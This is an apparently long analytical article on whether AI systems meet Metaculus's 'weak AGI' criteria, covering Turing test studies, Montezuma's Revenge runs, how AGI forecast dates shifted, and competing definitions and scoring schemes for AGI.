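If "reliably" means winning nine contests out of ten, a chatbot has to fool each judge about 68% of the time. It would have to seem more human than people do, so a perfect imitator would fail. GPT-4.5 meets this standard with Jones and Bergen's judges, but the standard is strange for a question whose tests are supposed to be easy for a typical college-educated person, because a person competing against GPT-4.5 would have convinced only 27% of the judges. It would make more sense to require a chatbot to do about as well as a person over many games, which would also remove most of the luck.

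ELIZA's row shows how lenient these judges were. If Loebner judges had been as easy to fool, an entrant no better than ELIZA would have had a 93% chance of winning at least one silver medal in ten years. Several chatbots reached the final each year, and none ever won the silver medal. People may now be more likely to mistake ELIZA for a person because they expect an AI to be fluent, but the difference in results is large enough to suggest that the Loebner judges were considerably harder to fool.

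### Better judges

Most of Jones and Bergen's judges did not use the adversarial questioning that Metaculus administrators had in mind. In 2024, 36% tried small talk, the most common approach, and only 13% asked about knowledge or reasoning. Judges who asked about logic or maths were right 78% of the time. This suggests that judges who knew what to ask would have been much harder to fool, though the people who asked these questions may have been better judges anyway.

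In the 2023 study, judges who said they knew more about language models were more accurate, as were those who had played more games. But in the 2024 study, judges who said they knew more did no better than the others. We can learn little about experts from either study, because knowing how language models work is different from having practised telling them apart from people.

*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argues that the gap between 2023's chatbots and a silver medal was huge. It suggests that a suitably fine-tuned GPT-4 would probably have been indistinguishable from a human in the 2018 selection round, which consisted of 20 fixed questions with no follow-ups. In the finals, though, experts would have questioned it for a total of 100 minutes and could have returned to any weak point they found.

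That argument relied partly on the author's experience of the website Human or Not, where two minutes had usually been enough to identify a chatbot. In a large study of games on the site, cited by Jones and Bergen, people who were talking to a bot recognised it as one only 60% of the time. The author may have been a better judge than most, but the Loebner organisers would also have wanted judges who were better than most.

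*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a Turing test held in Finnish. The researchers expected the language and culture to make imitation harder, which was reasonable because switching to a language other than English had been one of the more successful strategies in 2023. The judges still did no better than chance. In 36 games, 17 of their final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. The model met the standard the researchers had set in advance, but with so few games it is quite possible that judges would be right two-thirds of the time in a larger study.

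In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people and AI systems talked together in groups, and the people told the two apart with 72% accuracy. Message length was probably not the main clue. The AI systems' messages were on average more than three times as long as the humans', but people did about equally well against different families of models, even though some wrote much longer messages than others. Larger models were not harder to spot. Current models therefore don't automatically pass as human, and a model that passes in one setting may fail in another.

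Metaculus forecasters gave a median date of May 2029 for when an AI will first pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test. That test may be harder than the silver-medal test required for weak AGI, so the date doesn't necessarily apply to weak AGI.

Mollick's claim about GPT-4.5 is correct if a five-minute test with ordinary judges is enough. It has not been established for 25 minutes of questioning by people who know how to catch a chatbot. Testing that would require recruiting such judges and deciding how to handle requests that the model's developer has trained it to refuse.

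### Montezuma's Revenge

The last test was hard for game-playing programs because points are rare. In the first room, the explorer has to climb down a ladder, cross by a rope, get past a rolling skull and climb another ladder before picking up a key, which earns the first points.

Suppose, for illustration, that getting the key takes eight manoeuvres and a program pressing buttons at random has a one in ten chance of surviving each. One attempt in 100 million would succeed. If an attempt lasts ten seconds, the 100 hours the question allows are enough for only 36,000 attempts, so the program would almost certainly never score a point.

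Real programs ran into this difficulty. In 2015 DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, published a program that learned dozens of Atari games from the screen alone and beat skilled human players at many of them. It practised each game for the equivalent of about 38 days, more than nine times the limit in the weak AGI question, but still scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge.

Researchers got further by rewarding programs for exploring. A program that OpenAI published in 2018 received a bonus for reaching screens unlike any it had reached before, even when it wasn't scoring. It sometimes found all 24 rooms, but it needed about two billion frames, roughly ninety times the limit of 21.6 million, so the hard part of this test was now learning quickly enough.

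People learn Montezuma's Revenge much faster than systems that start with no knowledge of the world, because they already know that skulls are dangerous and that keys open doors. A language model that can interpret a screen has the same advantage, and it may also have read about the game. Such models fell short because they struggled to see the screen accurately, react in time and remember where they had been.

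GPT-4 had little chance of passing the video game test in March 2023. The public version couldn't take images, and GPT-4 could process only about 50 pages of text at once, far too few for a record of many hours of play. Nearly two years later, AI systems had improved only somewhat. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* reports that Operator, an OpenAI system that uses a web browser by looking at the screen, struggled with spatial relationships and contrasting colours.

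According to that account, weak AGI had been achieved "in spirit" in 2020 by GPT-3, which could write, and Agent57, a DeepMind program that beat a standard human score on all 57 games in a well-known Atari collection. The example shows why the question has a clause about unity, since neither system could do both.

Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) asks when an AI will learn the game in less than 30 minutes, a much tighter limit than the weak AGI test's 100 hours. In November 2025 the estimate was 29 April 2026, based on forecasts from only 62 people.

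### GPT-6 Astra reaches level 3

In September 2026 the investor Joey Krug posted a video of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, reaching level 3 of Montezuma's Revenge. His setup paused the game while the model reasoned. Krug wasn't sure that the run met the detailed criteria of the Metaculus question, and four parts of the question's wording are reasons for doubt.

The system must "learn" the game. A program such as DeepMind's starts out knowing nothing, and its scores visibly rise as it plays. Astra may have known the layout of the maze before it started, because maps and walkthroughs have been online for decades. The criteria don't appear to rule this out, but a run that relied on a memorised map would be a poor demonstration of learning. A judge could change the layout of the rooms and see whether Astra still found its way. Failing that, the judge would need a full record of its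 attempts, rather than a video of one successful run, to see whether it improved with practice.

The system must also explore "all 24 rooms". Each level is a version of the same 24-room maze, and a player can finish it by reaching the treasure at the bottom without entering every room. Astra got through the maze twice to reach level 3, but it could have missed some rooms. This is the easiest doubt to settle, because anyone with a complete recording can count the rooms. If Astra missed any, Krug could ask it to visit them.

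Whether a run meets the "visual inputs" requirement depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. In a similar experiment, reported in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*, an enthusiast called CozyBlaze had Astra play through Portal, a three-dimensional puzzle game. The harness gave Astra screenshots, but also information about the position of the player's character. The same help in Montezuma's Revenge would break the rule, since an Atari player has to work out where the explorer is by looking. To count Krug's run, a judge would need to inspect everything his harness sent to the model.

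The criteria ask for "the equivalent of" less than 100 hours of real-time play, which suggests a limit on how much experience the system gets, not on how slowly it can react. On this reading, the pauses in Krug's run are allowed, and only the time during which the game is running should count. Programs that learn Atari games normally run on an emulator that waits for their next move, and few people would say that this disqualifies them. Krug's run fails if "real-time play" instead means that the system must keep up with the game as a person does.

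The choice might not affect whether a system meets the 100-hour limit. CozyBlaze's harness also paused the game, and the Portal playthrough took about 24 hours, or about two with the pauses edited out. Astra made 3,336 tool calls, roughly one for every two seconds of play. Even with all the thinking time counted, a 24-hour run would be well within the limit. However, Portal is a different game, and CozyBlaze warned against treating the playthrough as a benchmark.

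Krug's video is therefore strong evidence that a general-purpose model can play Montezuma's Revenge well, but weaker evidence that one has met this condition as written. A second run, even with the same model, could remove most of the doubt if somebody published the harness and all the attempts, gave the model only the screen, and kept going until it had visited every room.

### Where this leaves the tally

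Mollick thought in February 2026 that only the Atari game was left. After Krug's run, the Turing test looks less certain than the game. Astra can probably do the Winograd schemas and the SAT, and the video suggests that it can handle the game, but the same system would also have to pass the Turing test. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 have the best Turing test results, and neither faced the expert judges that Metaculus administrators had in mind.

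| Test | Pass mark | GPT-4 in March 2023 | Later evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | 90% on WinoGrande or a similar set | Failed narrowly, with 87.5% | Claude 3 Opus scored 88.5% in 2024, and current models are much stronger | Small, but developers rarely publish scores now, and the problems have been online since 2019 |
| SAT mathematics | 75th percentile (600 in 2016), from page images alone | Scored 700, but received the questions as text | GPT-4o got 47 of 54 questions right on a practice test | Very small, though a strict test would use only images of the pages |
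| Turing test | Reliably good enough for the Loebner silver medal | Not tested in this form, and a later version did less well than real people in 2024 | Judges picked GPT-4.5 over a person in 73% of five-minute games, and GPT-5 in 59% of fifteen-minute games | Large, because the judges were not experts and "reliably" has no agreed meaning |
| Montezuma's Revenge | All 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play, from the screen alone | Almost certainly unable | GPT-6 Astra reached level 3 in September 2026 | Moderate, until someone checks the rooms, the inputs and the earlier attempts, and decides whether pauses are allowed |

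## Why forecast dates differ between weak AGI and stronger thresholds

In late October 2026, forecasters on Metaculus put the median date for weak AGI at 3 September 2027. Their median for the site's harder question, about the first "general AI" system, was 8 November 2030. Earlier that year, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave 2050 for its own version of AGI. These dates differ partly because they are for different events and partly because the groups disagree about AI. They also depend on when each group made its forecast, since forecasters on Metaculus have moved their dates by decades.

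### The weak AGI date since 2020

The Decoder reported the medians for early 2020 and July 2023, Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023) gives the one for October 2022, and Leong supplied the one for March 2023. The rest come from saved copies of Anthony's question page and of Metaculus's lists of questions. A copy can be older than the date it was saved, but the number of forecasters only goes up, which helps to put the copies in order.

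| Date of reading | Forecasters | Median date for weak AGI | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 20 | 2050 | About 30 |
| 31 October 2022 | Not given | 2028 | 5 to 6 |
| 24 March 2023 | Not given | About mid-2025 | A little over 2 |
| 18 July 2023 | 747 | January 2026 | 2.5 |
| Undated, probably 2024 | 1,523 | 21 October 2027 | About 3 |
| 21 December 2024 or earlier | 1,554 | 11 December 2026 | About 2 |
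| 18 July 2025 | 1,663 | 2 May 2027 | 1.8 |
| 31 August 2025 | 1,674 | 19 April 2027 | 1.6 |
| 30 October 2025 | About 1,700 | 17 October 2027 | 2.0 |
| 20 March 2026 | Not given | 11 April 2028 | 2.1 |
| 20 June 2026 | About 1,700 | 23 June 2028 | 2.0 |
| 26 July 2026 | About 1,800 | 23 August 2028 | 2.1 |
| 26 October 2026 | About 1,800 | 3 September 2027 | 0.9 |

The Decoder also wrote that the median had been October 2042 around July 2022, which is hard to reconcile with a median of 2028 in October 2022. Hadshar quoted a team of forecasters who noted during 2022 that the weak AGI median had moved six years closer that year. The median therefore probably started 2022 in the mid-2030s, so the table omits the 2042 figure.

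The forecast date for weak AGI moved about 25 years earlier between 2020 and March 2023. By July 2026 it had slipped by about three years, so weak AGI stayed roughly two years away while language models got much better. The date then moved nearly a year earlier between July and October 2026.

### Why weak AGI stayed two years away

Forecasters can keep predicting, year after year, that weak AGI is two years away without making a mistake. Suppose they think it has the same chance of arriving in any year, provided it hasn't arrived already. A median of two years then corresponds to a chance of about 29% a year, because the chance of two years without weak AGI is 0.71 × 0.71, or about a half. If a year passes without it, the chance for the next year is still 29% and the median is still two years away. Under this assumption, the chance that weak AGI would not arrive between March 2023 and July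 2026 was a little under one in three, so the wait was not very surprising.

But the assumption leaves out progress. Better models should have raised the chance for each year, so something else must have lowered it by about as much.

The best-supported explanation is that nobody was running the tests. The Loebner Prize had ended, developers had mostly stopped publishing WinoGrande scores, and no company had much reason to beat Montezuma's Revenge. The criteria also limit SAT papers in the training data, and a commenter on the betting question *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* predicted that nobody would exclude them "just to satisfy some Metaculus criteria". Forecasters who had assumed in 2023 that somebody would soon run all four tests had reason to push their dates back.

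The SAT limit probably mattered less than the commenter thought. Metaculus had removed it from the question by March 2026, which should have made the median forecast date earlier, but that date became six months later between October 2025 and March 2026. This is only weak evidence, since Metaculus may have removed the limit well before October.

Doubt about whether the question will ever resolve could have had a similar effect. Metaculus had set a precedent by resolving its question about the Loebner silver medal as "Ambiguous". However, few forecasters seem to have expected the weak AGI question never to resolve. Someone who did would put much of their probability after 2200, the latest date on the scale, and the community put only 2.3% there in August 2025, according to Anthony's page. Forecasters may still have expected a long argument over how to resolve it. Their upper quartile moved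 from October 2029 in the December 2024 copy to March 2032 in June 2026, further than the median did.

Forecasts made years ago and never updated are a less likely cause. Metaculus gives old forecasts less weight, and a forecast that isn't updated keeps its calendar date. If most forecasters had stopped updating in July 2023, the median would have stayed near January 2026. Instead it moved later, so active forecasters or newcomers must have moved it. Old forecasts may have slowed the change.

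Forecasters might also read only the question's title, not its criteria, and answer using their own idea of AGI. The evidence for this is thin. In October 2025, Anthony's page displayed "key factors" that users had suggested and voted on. A war over Taiwan starting before weak AGI had 27 votes, and an AI enrolling at an art school in Vienna had 22. None of the serious suggestions had more than one vote, and none of the displayed factors mentioned the four tests. This suggests some visitors weren't taking the page seriously, but the people who vote for jokes may not be the people who forecast.

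### The fall in autumn 2026

The median forecast moved nearly a year earlier in the three months that included the release of GPT-6 Astra and Joey Krug's video of it playing Montezuma's Revenge. The video is an obvious explanation, since it was the best evidence so far that a general-purpose model could pass the test that several people thought was the remaining obstacle to weak AGI.

The video can't be the whole explanation, because the median for general AI moved even more, from October 2032 to November 2030, and that question doesn't involve a video game. Forecasters had apparently become more optimistic about AI as a whole.

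They had also begun to take seriously the possibility that weak AGI already existed. In October the lower quartile was 23 September 2026, more than a month in the past, so forecasters gave a 25% chance that the question would resolve to that date or an earlier one. It can resolve to a past date because it uses the date on which somebody first described the system. In June the lower quartile had been 11 November 2026, so forecasters must since have moved probability to earlier dates, which rules out old, unchanged forecasts as the explanation. Many forecasters may have had Astra in mind, although the quartile doesn't show this.

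### The general AI question

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), which people often call the "strong AGI" question, opened seven months after the weak AGI question. Both questions have four tests and the same clause about a unified system. Manifold's betting market of the same name reproduces the strong AGI question's criteria and resolves by them.

| | Weak AGI | General AI |
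|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test at the standard of the Loebner silver medal | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, whose judges try to unmask the machine |
| Knowledge | 90% on Winograd schemas | 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on a test covering many fields |
| Problem-solving | SAT mathematics at the 75th percentile | 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming tasks, on the first attempt |
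| Action | All 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge | Assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions |
| People who could pass | A typical college-educated person | At least some humans |

The knowledge test uses MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, reports that GPT-3 scored about 43% on it in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Many later models scored in the high 80s, so this test was nearly within reach when forecasters still put general AI many years away. The programming test allows only one attempt per problem, so a model can't generate many programs and submit the best, but language models have improved fastest at this kind of task.

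The conversation test for the stronger threshold is harder than the one for weak AGI in most ways. It is longer, the AI system has to handle pictures and sound, and the judges must ask difficult questions designed to favour the human. It is easier in one respect, because a single well-designed demonstration is enough, while weak AGI requires a system to pass "reliably".

The later date is probably mainly due to the car assembly task, which requires a robot that can handle small parts. The weak AGI question has no similar requirement. Metaculus forecasters' median for a long, informed and adversarial Turing test is May 2029, which is earlier than any median for general AI in the table below. They therefore presumably expected another requirement to take longer, most likely the robot.

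| Date of reading | Weak AGI | General AI | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | About 12 |
| 24 March 2023 | About mid-2025 | About 2033 | About 8 |
| 18 July 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | 5.8 |
| December 2024 and February 2025 | December 2026 | April 2030 | 3.3 |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5.7 |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | 4.7 |
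| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3.2 |

Even the harder tests may not capture what people mean by AGI. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, bettors gave a 76% chance that the market's creator won't consider the system that resolves Metaculus's question general enough to be AGI. The creator worried that a model unable to develop new abilities for itself might qualify. That worry is reasonable, but the 76% is weak evidence because only seven people had traded, with play money.

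### Is a gap of several years inconsistent?

When the gap was about 11 years, some people thought forecasters were contradicting themselves. They pointed to another Metaculus question, where the forecast time from weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI was then less than a year. If superintelligence follows weak AGI that quickly, a system that can assemble a model car shouldn't take a decade longer.

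The three forecasts have since moved closer together but are still inconsistent. In October 2026 the median forecast for the time from weak AGI to superintelligence was 28.1 months. Counting from September 2027, that puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. In October 2025 the same calculation put superintelligence about three years before general AI. A superintelligent machine could presumably assemble a model car from instructions, as the general AI criteria require, particularly since the criteria let the developer supply a suitable robot.

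But medians can't simply be added. Suppose weak AGI is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 10 years away, and superintelligence is equally likely to follow 1, 2 or 10 years after that. Each wait has a median of 2 years. If the waits are independent, the nine equally likely totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 11, 11, 12, 12 and 20 years. Their median is 11 years, compared with 4 from adding the two medians. Forecasters could therefore expect superintelligence well after January 2030 without contradicting either answer.

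This defence is weaker if the two waits are linked. If a short wait for weak AGI always went with a short wait for superintelligence, the only possible totals in the example would be 2, 4 and 20 years, and the median would be 4. Some link is likely, since fast progress in AI would shorten both waits. The people who answered the superintelligence question may also have been unusually optimistic about the pace of progress. There were only 357 of them, compared with about 1,900 for the question about general AI.

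Weak AGI could arrive before general AI because a language model might pass all the weak AGI tests before anybody had built, or tried to build, a robot that can assemble the model car in the general AI test. But forecasters who expect weak AGI to speed up all other research, including robotics, need to explain why robots would still take years.

### Other targets and their dates

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, runs a panel of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* says the 2026 survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each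 job, measured against how people performed in 2025. According to Lee, it can cost at most five times what a human costs, and the survey ran from 20 April to 11 May.

This definition requires much more office work than the general AI question, including whatever tasks lawyers or accountants spend weeks on, but no physical skill. A system that passed all four tests for general AI might therefore not qualify, while one that couldn't handle physical objects could.

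The panel's date of 2050 also assumes that more than half of its members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute asked how likely this was, and in what year it would happen if it did. The median answers were an 80% chance and 2050. Someone who gave both answers would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at 40%, half of 80%, and would give a 50% chance only for a later year. Because the experts were forecasting agreement, they also had to allow for the time it might take to persuade their colleagues.

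AI Impacts, a research group, asks AI researchers when they expect "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median date was 2060 in its 2022 survey and 2047 in its 2023 survey, and a later figure is 2042. In the same two surveys, the median date for the full automation of labour was 2164 and then 2116. The 69-year gap in 2023 is hard to justify, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

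People also mix up definitions when they repeat such dates. Sarma and colleagues describe high-level machine intelligence in one place as outperforming humans at every task, and in another as doing most professions at least as well as a typical human. The second definition comes from an older survey and is much easier to meet. Language models drafted most of their text and researchers checked it, so such a slip isn't surprising.

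| Target | Forecasters | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI | Metaculus, October 2026 | September 2027 |
| An "automated coder" that can take over an AI company's programming | Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, April 2026 | 2028 |
| General AI | Metaculus, October 2026 | November 2030 |
| AGI by the Forecasting Research Institute's definition | Expert panel, spring 2026 | 2050, if the panel agrees by 2100 |
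| High-level machine intelligence | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |

### How much depends on the target and how much on the forecasters

The table can't separate the two, because each group answered different questions. A 2022 forecasting tournament comes closer to separating them. Its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts discussed the questions in teams over four months, although far fewer answered each question about AGI. Their forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

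One question asked when a single system would pass four tests. Three resembled tests in the general AI question: a two-hour adversarial Turing test, broad knowledge, and interview-level programming. The fourth was learning Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play. Another question asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote a well-known book on superintelligence, would affirm that AGI existed by certain years. It had no tests, so forecasters had to guess what would convince him.

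For the Bostrom question, Hadshar gives probabilities, not a median date. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. If the chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2100, it reaches 50% in about 2077. Experts gave 3%, 45.5% and 85% for the same years, so on the same assumption their chance reaches 50% in about 2056.

| | System passes the four tests | Bostrom affirms AGI |
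|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2060 | About 2077 |
| Experts | 2046 | About 2056 |

Superforecasters' dates for the tests and the Bostrom question were 17 years apart, and experts' dates were 10 years apart. The two groups differed from each other by 14 years on the tests and about 21 on the Bostrom question. By this rough measure, the choice of forecasters affected the date about as much as the choice of target. The samples were small, with between 12 and 34 people behind each figure and five AI specialists among the experts on the Bostrom question.

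A third group, the forecasters on Metaculus, had median dates of 2028 for weak AGI and 2040 for general AI on the day the tournament forecasts closed. A system that passed both sets of Metaculus tests could also pass the tournament's four tests, so Metaculus forecasters would presumably have dated those no later than about 2040. Superforecasters gave 2060, and the definitions can't explain that difference of about 20 years.

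Superforecasters gave still lower odds for vaguer or more economic targets. In a survey after the tournament, 78 of them gave a median chance of 13% that AGI would arrive by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The smaller group that forecast when AI would pass the four tests had given an even chance of that happening by 2060. Some of the gap could exist because different people answered, or because nobody scored the later survey. But a gap would also be expected if superforecasters agreed with David Mathers that passing such tests is a long way from automating labour.

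Experts disagree widely even when the target is clear. In a 2025 survey described by Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of unsolved problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less. Sarma and colleagues also found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reached very different dates for AGI.

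Sites like Metaculus may be biased towards early dates, because a question must be narrow to be resolvable, and narrow criteria are easier to meet. That fits the early dates for weak AGI in every comparison. It can't explain why the superforecasters gave different dates, since their four tests were just as narrow.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

Metaculus has a good record on short-term questions but no record on AGI, since no AGI question of this kind has resolved. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of research on forecasting by AI, cites a Brier score of 0.095 for human forecasters on 177 Metaculus questions, most of them unrelated to AI. A forecaster could get that score by giving the correct answer a probability of about 69% every time.

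The only score specific to AI is Vasco Grilo's figure of 0.254 over 13 questions, compared with 0.145 across all topics. If the score for a single question typically varies by about 0.25, the average of 13 is uncertain by 0.25/√13, or about 0.07. The gap between the two scores is only about one and a half times that and could be due to chance, so Metaculus forecasters may be no worse at AI than at other subjects. But 13 questions are also too few to show that they are good at it.

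The median dates forecast for weak AGI in March and July 2023 have both passed, and the question was still open in October 2026. Those forecasts will prove too early unless the judges decide that a system from 2025 or earlier passed all four tests. This is only a small test of the forecasts, because it is a single event and forecasters had given it only an even chance of happening by those dates.

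Elsewhere, forecasters have mostly underestimated the speed of AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts by superforecasters, experts and Todd himself with about 18 months of results. As a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most of the panel's, but AI reached 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected AI to be able to complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and it reached that level in April.

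Not every forecast missed in that direction. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic growth by now, and Todd found that the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and several of the benchmarks measure similar skills, so the forecasting errors on them aren't independent.

Forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks in 2025 and 2026, while the dates given for weak AGI in 2023 seem to have been too early. This may be because different people made the forecasts, but it would also make sense if the weak AGI date depended on more than AI's ability. A company that wants to advertise its model will run FrontierMath, but settling weak AGI requires someone to recruit judges who know how to recognize a chatbot. A forecaster could predict every benchmark score correctly and still be wrong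 by years about when that will happen.

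## Other definitions of AGI and their verdicts on existing systems

In October 2026, forecasters on Metaculus were still waiting for weak AGI, but AGI had existed since 2023 by some other definitions. People reach opposite verdicts on the same system because some definitions require skill at most tasks, while others require a full set of mental abilities, success at paid work, or quick learning.

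### DeepMind's levels

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2023) reviews nine earlier definitions before proposing its own framework. It starts from a loose description of AGI as a system "at least as capable as a human at most tasks". It then grades systems on performance, meaning how well they do a task compared with people, and generality, meaning the range of tasks on which they reach a given standard. Only non-physical tasks count, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.

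| Level | Performance | Example of a narrow system | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly's grammar checker | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the chess computer | None |
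| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

A general system is rated at a given level only if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. The percentiles compare it only with people who have the relevant skill, which matters for specialised skills. Most adults know no Finnish, so a system that knew a single phrase could outperform more than half of them, but it would have to know the language well to outperform half of fluent speakers.

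In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading chatbots were competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but only emerging at most others, including mathematics and getting facts right, so they classed the chatbots as "Emerging AGI". They didn't rate GPT-4 separately, but it was the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT.

Morris and colleagues described their placement of systems as approximate and did not propose a benchmark. They left open which tasks count and what share of them a system has to pass, though they expected the share to be very high but probably below 100%. Showing that a system hasn't reached a level is easier than showing that it has, because a critic only has to find things that people can typically do and the system can't.

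The label "Emerging AGI" is also ambiguous, because it could mean either the lowest grade of AGI or something that is not yet an AGI. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports the verdict as "Competent" narrow AI rather than any level of genuine AGI. Morris and colleagues did list the best language models as competent narrow AI for a subset of tasks, but that wasn't their overall conclusion. They thought that level 2, "Competent AGI", came closest to what most people had meant by AGI, and no public system had reached it. People can therefore quote the same table to support or deny the claim that DeepMind's researchers called ChatGPT an AGI.

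In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel noted that systems from about 2024 were still only at the emerging level of DeepMind's framework. They also drew up their own table of levels of generality for AI agents. DeepMind's framework sorts systems only into narrow and general, which can hide large differences. Suppose one system is competent at 5% of cognitive tasks and another at 45%, and both are emerging at the rest. Both are "Emerging AGI", although the second is competent at nine times as many tasks. A third system, competent at 55%, might be rated a whole level higher, depending on what the framework means by "most" tasks.

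This is a weakness of the labels rather than of the idea behind them. Morris and colleagues defined generality as a range of tasks, and a range can have any width. They also recommended that developers publish the mix of levels a model reaches on different tasks. That information would let a reader tell the 5% system from the 45% one, whatever the label.

In March 2026, DeepMind returned to the missing benchmark with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), which divides general intelligence into ten faculties, including memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition. The paper proposes testing each faculty with private, independently checked tasks and giving the same tasks to a large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. A system's score for each faculty would be the percentage of people it outperforms.

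This changes the comparison group from people who have a particular skill to people who finished school, which makes the median much easier for a system to reach in something like tax law. But if the ten faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. The true share is larger because people's abilities tend to be correlated, but many people with ordinary jobs and no unusual difficulties would still fall below the median in at least one faculty. A system that did the same would not necessarily be less general than a person.

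Burnell and colleagues illustrated their method with three hypothetical systems and didn't test any real ones, so neither GPT-4 nor GPT-6 Astra has a measured level. They considered existing benchmarks inadequate, especially for learning, attention, social cognition and knowledge of one's own thinking.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a single score instead of levels. It defines AGI as AI that equals or surpasses "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, and Gary Marcus, who had dismissed the sparks paper as a press release.

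Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model behind most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory by giving many people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people did well. For example, people who do well on vocabulary tests also tend to do well on tests of general knowledge, and people who do well on one test of quick reactions tend to do well on others. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, gave each a maximum of 10 points, and divided those points among narrower tasks. Systems are graded on the resulting 100-point scale, and only one that scores 100 is an AGI.

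| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4 got 4 points for mathematics, with 2 for arithmetic, 1 for algebra, 1 for probability and none for geometry or calculus. Both models got 4 of the 6 points for producing ideas and words fluently from memory, and none of the 4 for avoiding made-up facts.

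Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 zero for reasoning, which covers deduction, induction, planning, adapting to feedback and understanding other people's beliefs. GPT-4 had shown some skill at reasoning and planning in earlier tests, though not reliably. Hendrycks and colleagues awarded whole points for abilities that a system largely has, so an unreliable ability can count for nothing. Microsoft's researchers were looking at much the same behaviour, but they gave credit for partial success and found many early signs of these abilities.

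Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 zero for vision and wrote that it couldn't perceive images at all, although OpenAI had shown it the figures from an SAT exam. The zero fits the text-only version that OpenAI released to the public in March 2023. A version with image input might have earned some of the 4 points for visual perception.

Better handling of pictures and sound also accounts for much of GPT-5's improvement. Of the 30 points it gained over GPT-4, 4 are for vision, 6 for hearing and 2 for holding visual or mixed material in working memory. Someone who used both models only for text would have benefited from the other 18 points.

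Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledged that other weightings would be reasonable. Hearing counts for as much as reasoning, which many people would question. Without the 20 points for vision and hearing, GPT-4 would score 27 out of 80 (34%) and GPT-5 would score 47 out of 80 (59%). This narrows the gap between the two models but hardly changes GPT-5's percentage.

### What a zero for memory does to the total

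How the ten scores are combined matters far more than their weights. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, so it couldn't, for example, recall the ending of a novel that a user had shown it the day before. Adding up the points is the same as taking an average, so a zero lowers the total by at most 10 points. Under a minimum rule, which gives a system the score of its weakest ability, GPT-5 gets 0%.

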